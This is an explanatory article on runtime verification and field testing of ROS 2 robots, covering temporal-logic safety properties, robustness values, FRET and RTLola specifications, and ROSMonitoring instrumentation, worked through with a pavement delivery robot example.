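# Runtime verification and field-based testing for the safety of ROS-based robots

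## Robots built on ROS and the limits of checking them before deployment

The Robot Operating System (ROS) is open-source software that lets a robot's separate programs exchange messages. It also provides developer tools and many ready-made components for jobs such as navigation. ROS runs on top of an operating system such as Linux or Windows and, despite its name, is not one itself. Caldas, Piñera García and colleagues (2024), in *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems*, call ROS the de facto standard for developing robot applications. The current generation is ROS 2.

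Many robots that run on ROS now work in places that nobody can arrange in advance, such as pavements, hospital corridors and farmland. Engineers have two main ways of checking them in these conditions. In runtime verification, a program called a runtime monitor checks the robot's behaviour as it runs against a property, which is a requirement precise enough for a computer to decide whether the robot meets it. In field-based testing, engineers test the robot in its real operating environment, or in the laboratory with data from that environment. Both methods supplement checks made before deployment, which leave much unverified, partly because of how a ROS robot works internally.

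### A delivery robot on a pavement

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheeled robot meant for tasks like carrying parcels along a pavement. The robot steers by turning its left and right wheels at different speeds and can drive at up to 1.5 metres per second. Its controller issues a new command every 50 milliseconds. For safety, the robot must never stray more than one metre to either side of its planned path. Suppose also that the robot carries a laser scanner and that its path runs down the middle of a two-metre-wide pavement, with a wall on the left and a road on the right.

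The robot must keep |*e*| ≤ 1 m, where *e* is its sideways distance from the path. This distance changes at the rate *v* sin *θ*, where *v* is the robot's speed and *θ* is the angle between its heading and the path. At full speed and 30 degrees off course, the robot drifts sideways at 0.75 metres per second. If it starts in the middle of the pavement, it crosses the limit after 1.3 seconds, or about 27 commands.

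### From a laser reading to the wheels

Each program in a ROS system is a node. The delivery robot needs at least one node for the laser, one for localisation (working out where the robot is), one for planning and control, and one for the motors. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same chain of nodes in a restaurant robot.

Suppose the scanner measures 0.8 metres to the wall. The laser node puts this distance and the neighbouring measurements into a message and publishes it on a topic, a named stream that any number of nodes can subscribe to. The localisation node receives the scan, combines it with odometry, the record of how far the wheels have turned, and updates a probability distribution over the robot's possible positions and headings. Its best estimate, which it publishes on a second topic, now puts the robot 20 centimetres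 too far left. The controller compares this estimate with the path and publishes a velocity command with a forward speed *v* and a turning rate *ω*. The motor node converts the command into wheel speeds of *v* − *ωb*/2 for the left wheel and *v* + *ωb*/2 for the right, where *b* is the distance between the wheels. With *v* = 1 m/s, *b* = 0.5 m and a gentle right turn of *ω* = −0.4 radians per second, the left wheel runs at 1.1 m/s and the right at 0.9 m/s, and the robot curves back towards the middle.

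The same scan can also affect the motors by a shorter route. Nav2, the navigation software for ROS 2, includes a Collision Monitor, which the Nav2 documentation describes as an independent safety node placed after the controller. It can read the laser data directly, and when an obstacle enters a zone around the robot, it reduces the commanded velocity or replaces the command with a stop. One reading may therefore affect the motors through two sets of nodes, with different delays.

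Topics suit data that flows continuously, while services handle a single request and response, such as the planner requesting a map of the street. Long jobs such as "drive to number 14" call for an action. One node sends a goal, and another accepts or rejects it, reports progress and returns a result. The requesting node can cancel at any time. Developers treat an action as one channel, but *ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) explains that ROS 2 builds it from five: three services to submit the goal, fetch the result and cancel, and two topics for feedback and status. Each goal has an identifier that ties its messages together, and anyone who watches the five channels separately without using it loses track of which message belongs to which goal.

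This design suits monitoring. Publishers on a topic do not need to identify its subscribers, so a developer can observe the messages by adding one more subscriber, without changing the rest of the robot (Macenski, Foote and colleagues, *Robot Operating System 2*, 2022). The finite, time-stamped sequence of events that this observer collects during a run is called a trace, and it is the input to runtime verification.

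### What ROS 2 changed

In ROS 1, nodes found one another through a central name server, which Macenski and colleagues consider a single point of failure. ROS 2 does this without a central server. Each node announces itself on the network when it starts and periodically afterwards, and it connects directly to the nodes it needs.

Developers can also now choose how messages are delivered, through quality of service settings. "Reliable" delivery resends lost messages, while "best effort" does not. Best effort is the standard choice for sensor data, since a recent laser scan is usually more useful than a complete series of old ones. However, a topic's publisher and subscriber must have compatible settings. According to the ROS 2 documentation's *Quality of Service settings*, a subscriber that requests reliable delivery from a best-effort publisher gets no connection and therefore no messages,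 a problem that did not exist in ROS 1. A monitor with the wrong setting on the laser topic receives nothing and reports no violations, so at a glance it is hard to tell from a monitor on a robot that is behaving correctly. ROS 2 does raise an event when settings are incompatible, which a careful developer will handle.

ROS 2 also introduced managed life cycles for nodes. A managed node moves through defined states, including "unconfigured", "inactive" and "active", and the people who assemble the robot control the transitions. For example, they can keep the delivery robot's controller inactive until localisation is working.

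A new ROS 2 release appears every May. The twelfth, Lyrical Luth, came out in May 2026 and will be supported until May 2031, according to the ROS 2 Release Team's *ROS 2 Lyrical Luth Released!* The ROS 2 documentation's *Distributions* page lists three older releases that are still supported: Kilted Kaiju until December 2026, Humble Hawksbill until May 2027, and Jazzy Jalisco, on which Jäger and colleagues built their controller, until May 2029. Nodes from different releases may fail to communicate with each other, so a monitor normally has to use the same release as the robot it monitors. Support for ROS 1 ended in May 2025, according to endoflife.date's *ROS 2* page.

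### Four kinds of check

Engineers can look for faults in the code, a model of the robot, selected runs, or the run in progress.

Static analysis examines code without executing it. It takes little effort, and developers can repeat it after every change. In 2022, ROS 2 itself was checked with 13 static analysis tools and more than 30,000 tests. On the delivery robot, static analysis might find a variable that the controller reads before anything has set it. It cannot determine whether the wheels will grip on wet leaves, because it has no information about the pavement.

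Model checking works on a mathematical model of the system and, in its classic form, explores every state the model can reach. If no reachable state breaks the property, the result covers all behaviours of the model, including those no tester would have thought of. However, the number of states grows quickly. If a 100-metre stretch of the two-metre pavement is divided into five-centimetre squares and the robot's heading into five-degree steps, the robot alone has 5.8 million possible poses. Adding one pedestrian who may stand on any square raises the count to about 460 billion. Henkel, Lampacrescia and colleagues (2025), in *AS2FM*, conclude that exhaustive checking cannot cope with complete autonomous robots. Their tool translates models of ROS 2 nodes and their surroundings into a form suited to statistical model checking, which simulates runs of the model until there is enough evidence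 for or against the property. In a case study of a robot arm, the tool found real problems in under a second on an ordinary computer. But sampling can miss rare cases, and the result still concerns a model that depends on someone's prior assumptions about how the environment behaves.

Testing means running the real software on chosen cases. Chur and colleagues break a test case into a precondition, an input, an expected outcome and a postcondition. For the delivery robot, the precondition could be that it starts at a known position with the map loaded, and the input could be a goal 50 metres away. The expected outcome could be that the robot stays within one metre of the path, and the postcondition could be that it is standing at the right door with no errors in its log. Testers call whatever decides if the observed behaviour was correct the oracle. Here the oracle only has to compare distances,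 but one for "the robot was considerate to pedestrians" would be much harder to build. A passed test shows that one run went well, and how well other runs can be predicted from it depends on how well the testers chose their cases.

Runtime verification checks a single execution against a formal property, either live or afterwards from a recording. It needs no model of the weather or of passers-by, because the real ones are present. Caldas and colleagues identify limited coverage as its drawback, since the verdict applies only to the execution that was checked. The example shows two further limits. A live monitor that checks exactly |*e*| ≤ 1 m reports a violation only after the robot has exceeded that distance, so preventing the violation requires an earlier warning and something that acts on it. The distance *e* also comes from the robot's own localisation. If that node places the robot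 in the middle of the pavement while it is actually travelling along the kerb, the monitor will find the property satisfied.

### Why checks before deployment fall short

Caldas and colleagues consider it "impractical or even impossible" to guarantee a robot's correct behaviour at design time. The most general reason is that the environment is open. A robot on a street may encounter roadworks, snow, a delivery van on the pavement, a dog on a long lead, or several of these at once, and a test suite or model covers only the situations someone included in it.

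Simulation can multiply the test cases at little cost and without danger to anyone. The mapping study by Chur and colleagues found it to be the most common subject in research on robot testing. Its weakness is limited realism. The same study lists friction, material deformation and sensor noise among the differences between simulated and physical robots. Such differences can be decisive for a robot with a one-metre margin. In the work of Jäger and colleagues, a safety mechanism that looked one control period ahead kept the robot within its limit under idealised equations of motion, but not in a more realistic simulator or on the real machine.

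People are harder to simulate than friction, and they react to the robot. A pedestrian may step aside, step in the same direction as the robot, or stop to film it, and a child may put a foot in front of it to see what happens. Recordings of pedestrians made before the robot was on the street don't include these reactions.

Other failures arise inside the robot, between nodes that each work correctly when tested alone. Chur and colleagues trace many robot failures to such interactions, and point to nodes that run concurrently and update at different rates. Suppose the localisation node is briefly short of computing time and its position estimate reaches the controller 0.3 seconds late. At full speed, the robot has moved 45 centimetres by then. The localisation node computed the position correctly and the controller responded correctly to what it received, but the robot steers as if it were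 still at the earlier position. Whether this happens depends on processor load, network traffic and message settings, and testing either node alone will not reveal it.

The earlier checks are still needed, because it is far better to find a fault through static analysis or simulation than on a pavement with people on it. But a clean record before deployment is evidence only about the code, the model and the chosen runs, and some dangerous behaviour will not appear until the robot is in the field.

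### Safety and task success

Safety and success are separate requirements: a robot is safe if it does no harm, and it succeeds if it completes its task. Chur and colleagues set both kinds of requirement for their restaurant robot, which must be able to reach the tables and the kitchen, and must not crash into people or exceed 0.8 metres per second.

A robot can fail at its task without harming anyone, or complete it unsafely. If a delivery robot loses confidence in its position, stops at the side of the pavement and calls for help, the parcel is late but nobody is hurt. If it cuts across the edge of the road to get round a crowd, it may arrive on time but has put people at risk. *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (2026) reports outdoor trials in which one controller led a person across an S-shaped wooden bridge in about 21 seconds on average over three runs. That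 controller took no account of where the person was walking, and the person collided with the boundary of the course in all three runs. The completion times were consistent and would not have revealed this problem. A second controller caused no such collisions, but at higher speeds the robot itself hit something twice and the experimenters had to step in.

A robot can satisfy a safety requirement without doing its job. For example, a delivery robot that stays in the depot never strays from its path. Operators therefore need to measure safety and task completion separately.

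The one-metre limit covers only some of the ways the robot could do harm. A robot can follow its path perfectly and still drive into someone standing on it. The limit also applies to a single point on the robot, roughly its centre. On the two-metre pavement, a robot one metre to the right of its path satisfies the requirement even though its centre is above the kerb and half its body is over the road. To keep a robot 60 centimetres wide entirely on that pavement, the operator would have to tighten the limit to 70 centimetres, and further to allow for localisation errors.

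## Writing safety requirements as formal properties

A runtime monitor compares a trace with a property, so somebody first has to write the property. The work usually starts from a hazard. For the delivery robot, one hazard is drifting off the pavement into traffic. An engineer answers it with a requirement in English, such as "the robot shall stay close to its planned path", and then has to settle what that sentence leaves open: how close, measured from which point on the robot, and whether the limit still applies while a technician carries the robot to a van. If the answers are one metre, the centre, and only while the controller is active, the requirement becomes

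always (controller active → |*e*| ≤ 1 m)

where the arrow means "if … then" and *e* is again the sideways distance from the path. For a trace that covers only periods when the controller is active, this shortens to "always |*e*| ≤ 1 m", which a program can evaluate sample by sample.

*Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) formalises requirements on a larger scale, for a robot that helps people to dress. It turns 146 English requirements from a hazard analysis into 117 distinct formal ones. The number fell because separate hazards often required the same behaviour, but some requirements had to be split. For example, for the hazard that the user obstructs the robot's path, the original analysis recommended tracking the user, a warning at a boundary "and/or" an emergency stop, and this became three requirements.

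The team had to replace vague words in the requirements with numbers. "In a timely manner" became "within 30 seconds" in one requirement, and "a high level of accuracy" became a probability of at least 0.9. A specialist in robot-assisted dressing supplied these figures from laboratory experience. Over ten weeks, the team spent about ten hours with this specialist clarifying what the requirements meant.

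### Safety, liveness and the third verdict

In logic, a safety property is a claim that something bad never happens, and a liveness property is a claim that something good eventually happens. "The robot never strays more than one metre" is a safety property, and "the robot eventually reaches number 14" is a liveness property. The terms describe the form of a claim, not whether violating it could injure someone. "The robot never drives slower than 0.2 m/s" is a safety property, although it concerns punctuality. "After someone presses the emergency button, the robot eventually stops" contains a liveness requirement, and someone could die if the robot violates it.

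The distinction matters because a trace is finite. One sample with |*e*| = 1.1 m refutes "always within one metre", whatever the robot does afterwards, but no number of good samples can confirm it, because the next one may be bad. The robot's arrival confirms "eventually reaches number 14", but no amount of waiting can refute it.

A monitor needs three verdicts. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) gives the standard definition, in which the verdict is "satisfied" if every possible continuation of the trace satisfies the property, "violated" if every continuation violates it, and "not yet decided" otherwise. A delivery robot that obeys its one-metre limit for a year still gets "not yet decided", which an operator should read as "no violation so far".

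For some properties, a monitor can never reach a conclusive verdict. Amjad and colleagues give the example "every request is eventually acknowledged". Whatever has happened so far, every request may still be acknowledged, or some request may never be. A monitor for "when a passer-by presses the help button, an operator eventually replies" would therefore run forever without a result. A deadline solves this problem. If the operator must reply within 60 seconds, the monitor can report "violated" as soon as one press has gone unanswered for that long.

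An engineer who analyses a finished delivery can also treat the end of the recording as the end of the behaviour. A requirement such as "always within one metre" can then be satisfied. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) describes a monitoring library that interprets formulas over finite signals in this way. The verdict is definite, but it applies only to the recorded period.

### Temporal logics

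Engineers usually write such properties in a temporal logic, which combines ordinary statements like "the robot is moving" with operators that refer to time. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the most common choice in robotics, according to surveys cited in *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions* (2025). LTL treats a run as a sequence of steps. The operator G means "at every step from now on", F means "at some step from now on", and X means "at the next step". The formula *p* U *q* ("*p* until *q*") means that *q* holds at some step and *p* holds at every step before that. The symbol ¬ means "not".

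| Logic | Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | The robot does not move while its position is unknown | G(lost → ¬moving) |
| Past-time LTL | The robot has only ever moved after loading its map | H(moving → O loaded) |
| Metric temporal logic | The robot stops within 2 s of losing its position | G(lost → F[0,2] stopped) |
| Signal temporal logic | The robot stays within one metre of its path | G(−1 ≤ *e* ≤ 1) |

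In past-time LTL, the operator H ("historically") means "at every step so far", and O ("once") means "at some step so far". A monitor can evaluate these formulas immediately because everything they refer to has already happened. For this reason, Yamaguchi and colleagues consider past operators better suited to live monitoring.

LTL measures time in steps, not seconds. Metric temporal logic adds intervals, so F[0,2] means "at some moment within the next two seconds". Signal temporal logic (STL) keeps the intervals and also lets formulas compare measured quantities with numbers. An LTL formula could use the statement "inside the limit", but a separate program would have to compute it, and the formula would receive only true or false, not the distance.

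### How close the robot came to the limit

Because STL works with numbers, it can give more than a verdict. Its robustness value measures how far a trace is from the boundary between satisfying and violating the property. For "always within one metre" it is

*ρ* = minimum over time of (1 − |*e*|)

Suppose a trace contains errors of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 m. The margins below the 1 m limit are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1 m, and the robustness is the smallest of these, 0.1 m. A fourth sample with an error of 1.3 m would lower the robustness to −0.3 m. Positive robustness means that the trace satisfies the property, and negative robustness means that the trace violates it.

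A comparison such as *x* > *c* has the value *x* − *c*, and "not" reverses the sign. "And" and "always" take the minimum of their parts, while "or" and "eventually" take the maximum. During a run, the value for an "always" property can only stay the same or fall. A live monitor can therefore show the smallest margin so far, and an operator can watch it shrink before any violation.

The margin also helps determine whether the robot could have crossed the limit between samples. If the localisation node reports every 50 milliseconds, a robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s can move at most 7.5 cm between reports. Provided that the position estimates are right, a robustness of 0.1 m in the samples therefore rules out a crossing between them, but a robustness of 0.01 m does not.

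However, a single number for a whole run omits much of what happened. A robot that reached 0.9 m once gets the same value as one that stayed there for ten minutes.

### A requirement with a deadline

Consider the rule "if an obstacle is nearer than 0.8 m, speed falls to 0.1 m/s within 0.5 s". With *d* for the distance to the nearest obstacle and *v* for speed, the STL formula is

G(*d* < 0.8 → F[0,0.5] *v* ≤ 0.1)

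A separate check starts at each moment when an obstacle is too close, and each check has a deadline half a second later. In this trace, the obstacle first comes within 0.8 m at 2.0 s and stays within that distance, and the speed reaches 0.1 m/s at 2.6 s.

| Time | Trace | Check opened at 2.0 s | Whole property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2.0 s | No obstacle within 0.8 m | Not open | Not yet decided |
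| 2.0 s | Obstacle nearer than 0.8 m, robot still fast | Not yet decided | Not yet decided |
| 2.3 s | Speed falling but above 0.1 m/s | Not yet decided | Not yet decided |
| 2.5 s | Speed still above 0.1 m/s at the deadline | Violated | Violated |
| 2.6 s | Speed reaches 0.1 m/s | Violated | Violated |

The monitor can report the violation at 2.5 s, before the robot slows down. The slowing at 2.6 s meets the deadline of the check that opened at 2.1 s, but the property is still violated because one check has failed. If the robot had slowed by 2.4 s, the check that opened at 2.0 s would have been satisfied, but the whole property would have remained undecided because another obstacle might appear later.

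This formula refers to the future, which a live monitor cannot observe. Yamaguchi and colleagues' library therefore rewrites it in terms of the past: if an obstacle was too near exactly 0.5 s ago, then at some moment since, the speed has been 0.1 m/s or less. The monitor can evaluate the rewritten formula from data it already has, but its verdict is delayed by the original formula's longest look-ahead, here 0.5 s.

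Robustness is harder to interpret for this rule. Suppose the obstacle was 0.75 m away at 2.0 s and the lowest speed before the deadline was 0.3 m/s. The obstacle was 0.05 m inside the distance at which the rule applies, and the speed was 0.2 m/s too high. For the check that starts at 2.0 s, the formula takes the larger of −0.05 and −0.2, which is −0.05. This value is close to zero because moving the obstacle back 0.05 m would have satisfied the formula, not because the robot had almost slowed down enough. The calculation also compares metres with metres per second.

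Yamaguchi and colleagues support a variant of STL that separates inputs, such as the obstacle's position, from outputs, such as the robot's speed. Measured on the output alone, the robustness is −0.2. The variant also shows when a run satisfies the rule without testing it. If nothing comes closer than 1.8 m, ordinary STL gives a comfortable robustness of 1.0, although the robot never had to brake. The variant gives an infinite value instead.

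### Other ways to write a property

Temporal logic is compact, but it is awkward for averages, counts and trends. Stream languages handle these well. A specification in RTLola, which Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025), in *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring*, introduce with examples from drones, works rather like a spreadsheet that gains a row whenever new data arrive. Input streams hold sensor values, output streams hold calculations, and triggers raise alarms. If *e* is positive towards the road, an early warning for the delivery robot could look like this:

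```
input e: Float
output margin: Float := 1.0 - e
output shrinking: Bool := margin.offset(by: -1).defaults(to: margin) > margin
trigger shrinking && margin < 0.3 "Drifting towards the road"
```

The `offset` expression fetches the previous value, and `defaults` supplies one for the first row, which has no predecessor. The trigger fires when the robot is more than 70 centimetres off its path and still moving outwards. If the robot is drifting sideways at 0.75 m/s, the trigger fires 0.4 seconds before it crosses the limit.

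RTLola can also average a signal over the last two seconds, even when messages arrive irregularly, and keep a separate stream for each robot in a fleet. *Real-time Stream-based Monitoring* (Faymonville, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a monitor that flags any robot car that picks up passengers off the road more than five times in eight hours. For many specifications, the tool can calculate before deployment how much memory the monitor will need, which matters on a small onboard computer. Programmers can learn the language without training in logic, but an RTLola specification is itself a small program and can contain programming errors.

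The Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), developed at NASA, starts from English instead. Its language, FRETISH, has fixed slots for the mode in which a requirement applies, the condition, the component, the word "shall", the timing and the response. FRET translates the sentence into metric temporal logic, in both a future and a past form, as Perez, Mavridou and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring ROS2*, describe. With one tick for each 50-millisecond control period, the obstacle rule becomes:

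Whenever obstacle_distance < 0.8 Robot shall within 10 ticks satisfy speed <= 0.1

A manager or a safety inspector can read this requirement, but its small words still need care. Replacing "whenever" with "upon" would start a check only at the moment the obstacle comes near. A robot that slows down in time and then speeds up again with the obstacle still in front of it would satisfy the "upon" version, but it would violate the "whenever" version once it had kept its speed up for more than half a second. FRET provides diagrams and a simulator that show such differences.

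*Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) describes the limits of FRET's language in four projects: an aircraft engine controller, a lung ventilator, an inspection rover and a robot arm that grasps spent rocket stages. The language lacked quantifiers, the logical equivalents of "every" and "some", so 7 of the rover's 28 requirements had to use auxiliary variables instead. A rule for a pavement robot that applies to "every pedestrian within two metres" would need the same treatment, for example a variable for the distance to the nearest pedestrian, calculated by another program. Changes between operating modes were also awkward to write.

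FRET can check whether a set of requirements is realisable, meaning that some system could meet all of them at once. Chakraborty and colleagues used this check to find a conflict in the dressing robot's requirements. One requirement obliged the robot to confirm a command immediately in case of ambiguity or risk. Two others applied when speech was incomplete or background noise was too loud, and obliged the robot to use several channels of communication before confirming. The check ignores probabilities, though, and it timed out on some groups of requirements. For STL, *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) describes efficient consistency checking of a whole set of requirements as an important open problem.

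Specification patterns let engineers state requirements without writing formulas themselves. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) distils 245 mission requirements from the robotics literature into 22 templates, such as patrolling an area or visiting places in order. An engineer picks a template and fills in the locations, and a tool called PsALM generates the formula. The patterns covered 1,154 of 1,251 existing mission specifications, or 92%. They describe where a robot goes, what it does there and in what order, so they suit requirements like "collect the parcel before driving to number 14". They cannot directly express the one-metre limit or the half-second rule, because their logics don't include distances or deadlines.

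ROS-specific languages refer directly to topics and messages, which makes them convenient for the developers who built the robot. Perez and colleagues compare several. In DeRoS, a developer can specify both a rule and the robot's response to a violation. Conditions in ROSRV may contain arbitrary program code, so they can express almost anything, but their evaluation time has no guaranteed limit. Rules that name topics need changing when a developer renames a topic or moves the rule to another robot. FRET requirements omit these details, and engineers map variables to topics in a separate file. Caldas and colleagues add scenario-based languages, in which engineers describe desired or undesired behaviour through example situations.

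### Mistakes in the formula

A monitor checks the formula it is given, even if that formula misstates the requirement. Menghi and colleagues give an example of a wrong formula that an expert could plausibly write. The robot should visit the kitchen and then the office, and the formula is F(kitchen ∧ F office), where ∧ means "and". This holds if the robot reaches the kitchen and is later in the office, but it also holds if the robot goes to the office first, then to the kitchen and then back to the office. To exclude this second case, the engineer must add ¬office U kitchen, which requires the robot to stay out of the office until it reaches the kitchen.

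Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) measured how common such errors are in *Little Tricky Logic*. They asked students on a university logic course and researchers who already knew LTL to translate short English sentences into formulas. In the main student survey, 47% of the answers were wrong, compared with 28% of the researchers' answers. Both groups made fewer errors when translating from LTL into English, with 23% of the students' answers and 15% of the researchers' answers wrong.

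The most frequent mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always". Without the G at the front, the obstacle rule applies only to the first moment of the run. If no obstacle is near when the robot starts, the verdict is immediately and permanently "satisfied", even if the robot later drives at full speed towards an obstacle.

Reviewers may not catch errors in a formal specification. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people specifications for a team in a simple capture-the-flag game and asked whether each was valid, meaning that every plan that met it would win. Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would be expected to score slightly higher. Participants tended to accept specifications that allowed their team to lose, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right. Familiarity with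 formal methods improved scores somewhat, but replacing the symbols with indented English or a decision tree made no significant difference.

The task was harder than reading one safety rule because participants had to imagine every plan that a formula would permit. But a safety reviewer has to do much the same. Running the formula on example traces, including some that should fail, is a better test than reading it.

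### A correct formula for the wrong requirement

The obstacle rule can be a perfect translation of its English sentence and still fail to prevent a collision. Suppose the robot is travelling at 1.5 m/s when an obstacle appears 80 centimetres ahead, and it brakes evenly to 0.1 m/s in half a second. It covers 40 centimetres and satisfies the rule. It may then continue at 0.1 m/s and hit the obstacle four seconds later without violating the rule. If the obstacle is an oncoming cyclist, the distances are wrong because they depend on the rule's unstated assumption that obstacles stand still.

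There is another gap. The formula asks only that the speed reach 0.1 m/s at some moment within each half-second, so a robot could brake, accelerate briefly and brake again. A stricter version is

G(H[0,0.5] *d* < 0.8 → *v* ≤ 0.1)

This property requires the speed to be at most 0.1 m/s whenever an obstacle has been too close for the whole of the last half-second. It rules out the bursts of speed, but the half-second restarts if the laser misses the obstacle in a single scan. The engineer has to decide which weakness matters more on a pavement, because that can't be derived from the logic.

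Some requirements depend on a term that has no obvious measurement. "Do not startle pedestrians" is a reasonable requirement for a delivery robot, but no sensor on the robot measures fright. An engineer can write substitutes that a monitor can check, such as a speed of at most 0.5 m/s within 1.2 metres of a person and a limit on acceleration near people. A robot that silently approaches someone from behind at 0.4 m/s satisfies both limits but may still make that person jump. Driving past at 0.8 m/s violates the speed limit, but probably frightens nobody if the person has watched the robot approach. The substitutes are useful, but the monitor's verdict concerns speed and distance, and only observation of real pedestrians can show how well these stand in for fright.

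The dressing robot is required to detect potential collisions with a probability of at least 0.9. A single run cannot establish a probability, so checking this requirement takes data from many potential collisions. It also takes an independent record of the ones the robot failed to detect, because those are missing from its own messages.

### Projects without formal specifications

A practical objection is that real projects seldom have formal requirements for a monitor to check. *DeepSTL* (Jie He, Ezio Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) describes a verification engineer whose colleagues resist formal methods, and attributes much of the resistance to the effort of learning to translate English into logic. Farrell and colleagues report that the developers of the rocket-stage arm had nearly finished the system but had no detailed formal requirements when verification began.

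Patterns and structured English are the main aids for writing safety requirements as formal properties. For the rocket-stage arm, the verification team retrospectively wrote 20 requirements in FRETISH, the structured English used by the FRET tool. For the aircraft engine controller, 14 English requirements and 20 test cases became 42 formal requirements through discussions with the industrial partner. In both projects, the partners found that FRET's diagrams and explanations helped them look at their system from different perspectives.

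This shows that the approach works when specialists are available. Chakraborty and colleagues also had a FRET expert check every requirement. Neither team measured how many mistakes an ordinary robotics engineer would make alone. That number may not be small, since Siu and colleagues found that English wording did not improve people's judgements.

Automatic translation may reduce the effort further. In 2025, *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* still described language models as prone to errors in this task and needing careful human supervision. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) proposes a closed-loop framework for translating natural language into STL. Even with a flawless translator, whoever writes the requirement must still decide what time limit "timely" means.

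A project can begin monitoring with a few rules about speed, distance and position, before it has a complete specification. Running the monitors is a good way to find out whether the rules are right. When Farrell and colleagues ran their monitors for the rocket-stage arm in simulation and on the physical test bed, they found and corrected errors in the requirements.

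## Connecting a monitor to a ROS system

Instrumentation is the code and configuration that extract events from a robot and pass them to a monitor. To monitor "always |*e*| ≤ 1 m", someone has to find the topic that carries the robot's position, compute *e* from it and the planned path, and decide how the monitor will receive the messages.

### Inside or outside, live or recorded

A developer can build the monitor into a node's code. The monitor can then access the node's internal variables and needs no network messages, but if it crashes, it may crash the controller too. A monitor outside the node can access only what the node receives and publishes. If the delivery robot's controller calculates *e* internally and never publishes it, an outside monitor has to calculate it again.

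According to the RTLola tutorial by Baumeister and colleagues, this choice depends on the purpose of monitoring. Developers debugging their own component need its internal state. To validate a component from another company, an engineer writes the specification independently and uses only the component's inputs and outputs. RTLola's interpreter supports both, as a library for Rust programs and as a standalone application.

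The same RTLola specification can run on live data or on a recording. A monitor that reads a recording cannot prevent failures, but it takes no computing time on the robot, and an engineer can correct the formula and run it again on the same delivery. But someone has to decide what to record. The diagnostic tool *ros2_medkit*, last updated in November 2026, needs no formal properties. It turns error logs and failed actions into fault reports and saves a recording of the moment. However, a robot that drifts 1.2 metres off its path while every node reports success may never trigger such a recording.

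An outside monitor can either observe messages or intercept them. An observing monitor subscribes to the topic like any other node. The robot keeps running if the monitor crashes, but the monitor can only report what it finds. An intercepting monitor receives each message first and passes it on, so it can hold back a dangerous command. However, it delays every message, and if it is placed between the controller and the motors and crashes, the motors stop receiving commands.

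### ROSMonitoring step by step

ROSMonitoring (2020) supports both positions. Its generated ROS nodes handle the messages, and a separate program, the oracle, evaluates the property.

The engineer first writes a configuration file. Suppose that the delivery robot's controller publishes velocity commands on the topic `/cmd_vel` and that no command may exceed 1.5 m/s. The main fields could look like this:

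```
monitors:
  - monitor:
      id: speed_monitor
      log: ./speed_events.jsonl
      oracle:
        url: 127.0.0.1
        port: 8080
      topics:
        - name: /cmd_vel
          type: geometry_msgs.msg.Twist
          action: filter
```

The last line sets how the monitor treats messages and has nothing to do with ROS actions. The alternative to `filter` is `log`.

A generator then reads the file and produces a monitor node in Python. It also edits the launch files, which start the robot's nodes, so that the controller publishes to a different topic, such as `/cmd_vel_mon`. This change, called remapping in ROS, doesn't require editing the controller's code. The monitor subscribes to the new topic and republishes messages on `/cmd_vel`, which the motor node still subscribes to.

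When the controller commands 1.7 m/s, the monitor converts the message into a JSON event and sends it to the oracle over a network connection. The oracle evaluates the property and returns "violated", and the monitor withholds the command. A live monitor set to `log` would let the command through and publish a warning.

The oracle only has to read JSON and return a verdict, so engineers can use past-time LTL, metric temporal logic, STL or a language of their own without changing the ROS side. However, every event requires an exchange of messages between the monitor and the oracle. In filter mode, as Paltrinieri and Ferrando describe it, the monitor waits for each verdict before it forwards anything.

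*ROSMonitoring 2.0* (Ghaffari Saadat, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) splits the third verdict, "not yet decided", into provisional satisfaction and provisional violation, and its filter blocks service calls on either a provisional or a definite violation. This works well for "always below 1.5 m/s", which counts as provisionally satisfied until a command breaks it. But "the robot eventually reaches number 14" counts as provisionally violated until the robot arrives. A filter that applied this rule to movement commands would block the first one, and the robot would never leave. For liveness properties like this one, which have no deadline, the monitor should therefore log its verdicts rather than use them to filter commands.

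### Services and message order in version 2.0

The original ROSMonitoring handled only topics. Version 2.0 added services by placing the monitor between the client and the server. The monitor acts as the server for the node that makes a request and as a client for the real server. The oracle checks the request before the monitor forwards it, and the service does not run if the request violates the property. The oracle also checks the response before the monitor returns it.

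The second addition concerns message order. Messages on one topic normally arrive in the order in which a node published them, but messages on different topics may arrive out of order. Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues give the example of a drone in which one node publishes the battery charge as a percentage and a supervisor node publishes a status of healthy, warning or critical. If the status "warning" reaches the monitor before the reading of 40% that caused it, the monitor finds no matching reading and reports a violation that never happened.

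Version 2.0 records a publication time on each message and keeps a separate queue for each channel. It waits until every queue holds at least one message, then sends the oracle the message with the earliest time. If each channel delivers its messages in order, no older message can still be on its way at that point.

The method delays every verdict until a message arrives on the channel with the least frequent messages. Suppose an engineer puts the delivery robot's position, published 20 times a second, in the same ordered set as a help button that passers-by press once a day. The monitor would then deliver no verdicts on the one-metre limit until somebody pressed the button.

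Ordering can also halt the robot. In the battery example, the supervisor calls a service to change the colour of a warning light and waits for the reply. The monitor cannot release this call until the next battery reading has come through, but the supervisor processes no readings while it waits, so each blocks the other. Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues avoided this by moving the call out of the supervisor's code for processing readings. They also added topics that recorded which readings the supervisor had accepted. The application therefore had to be changed before the monitor could check it, although ROSMonitoring is meant to work without such changes.

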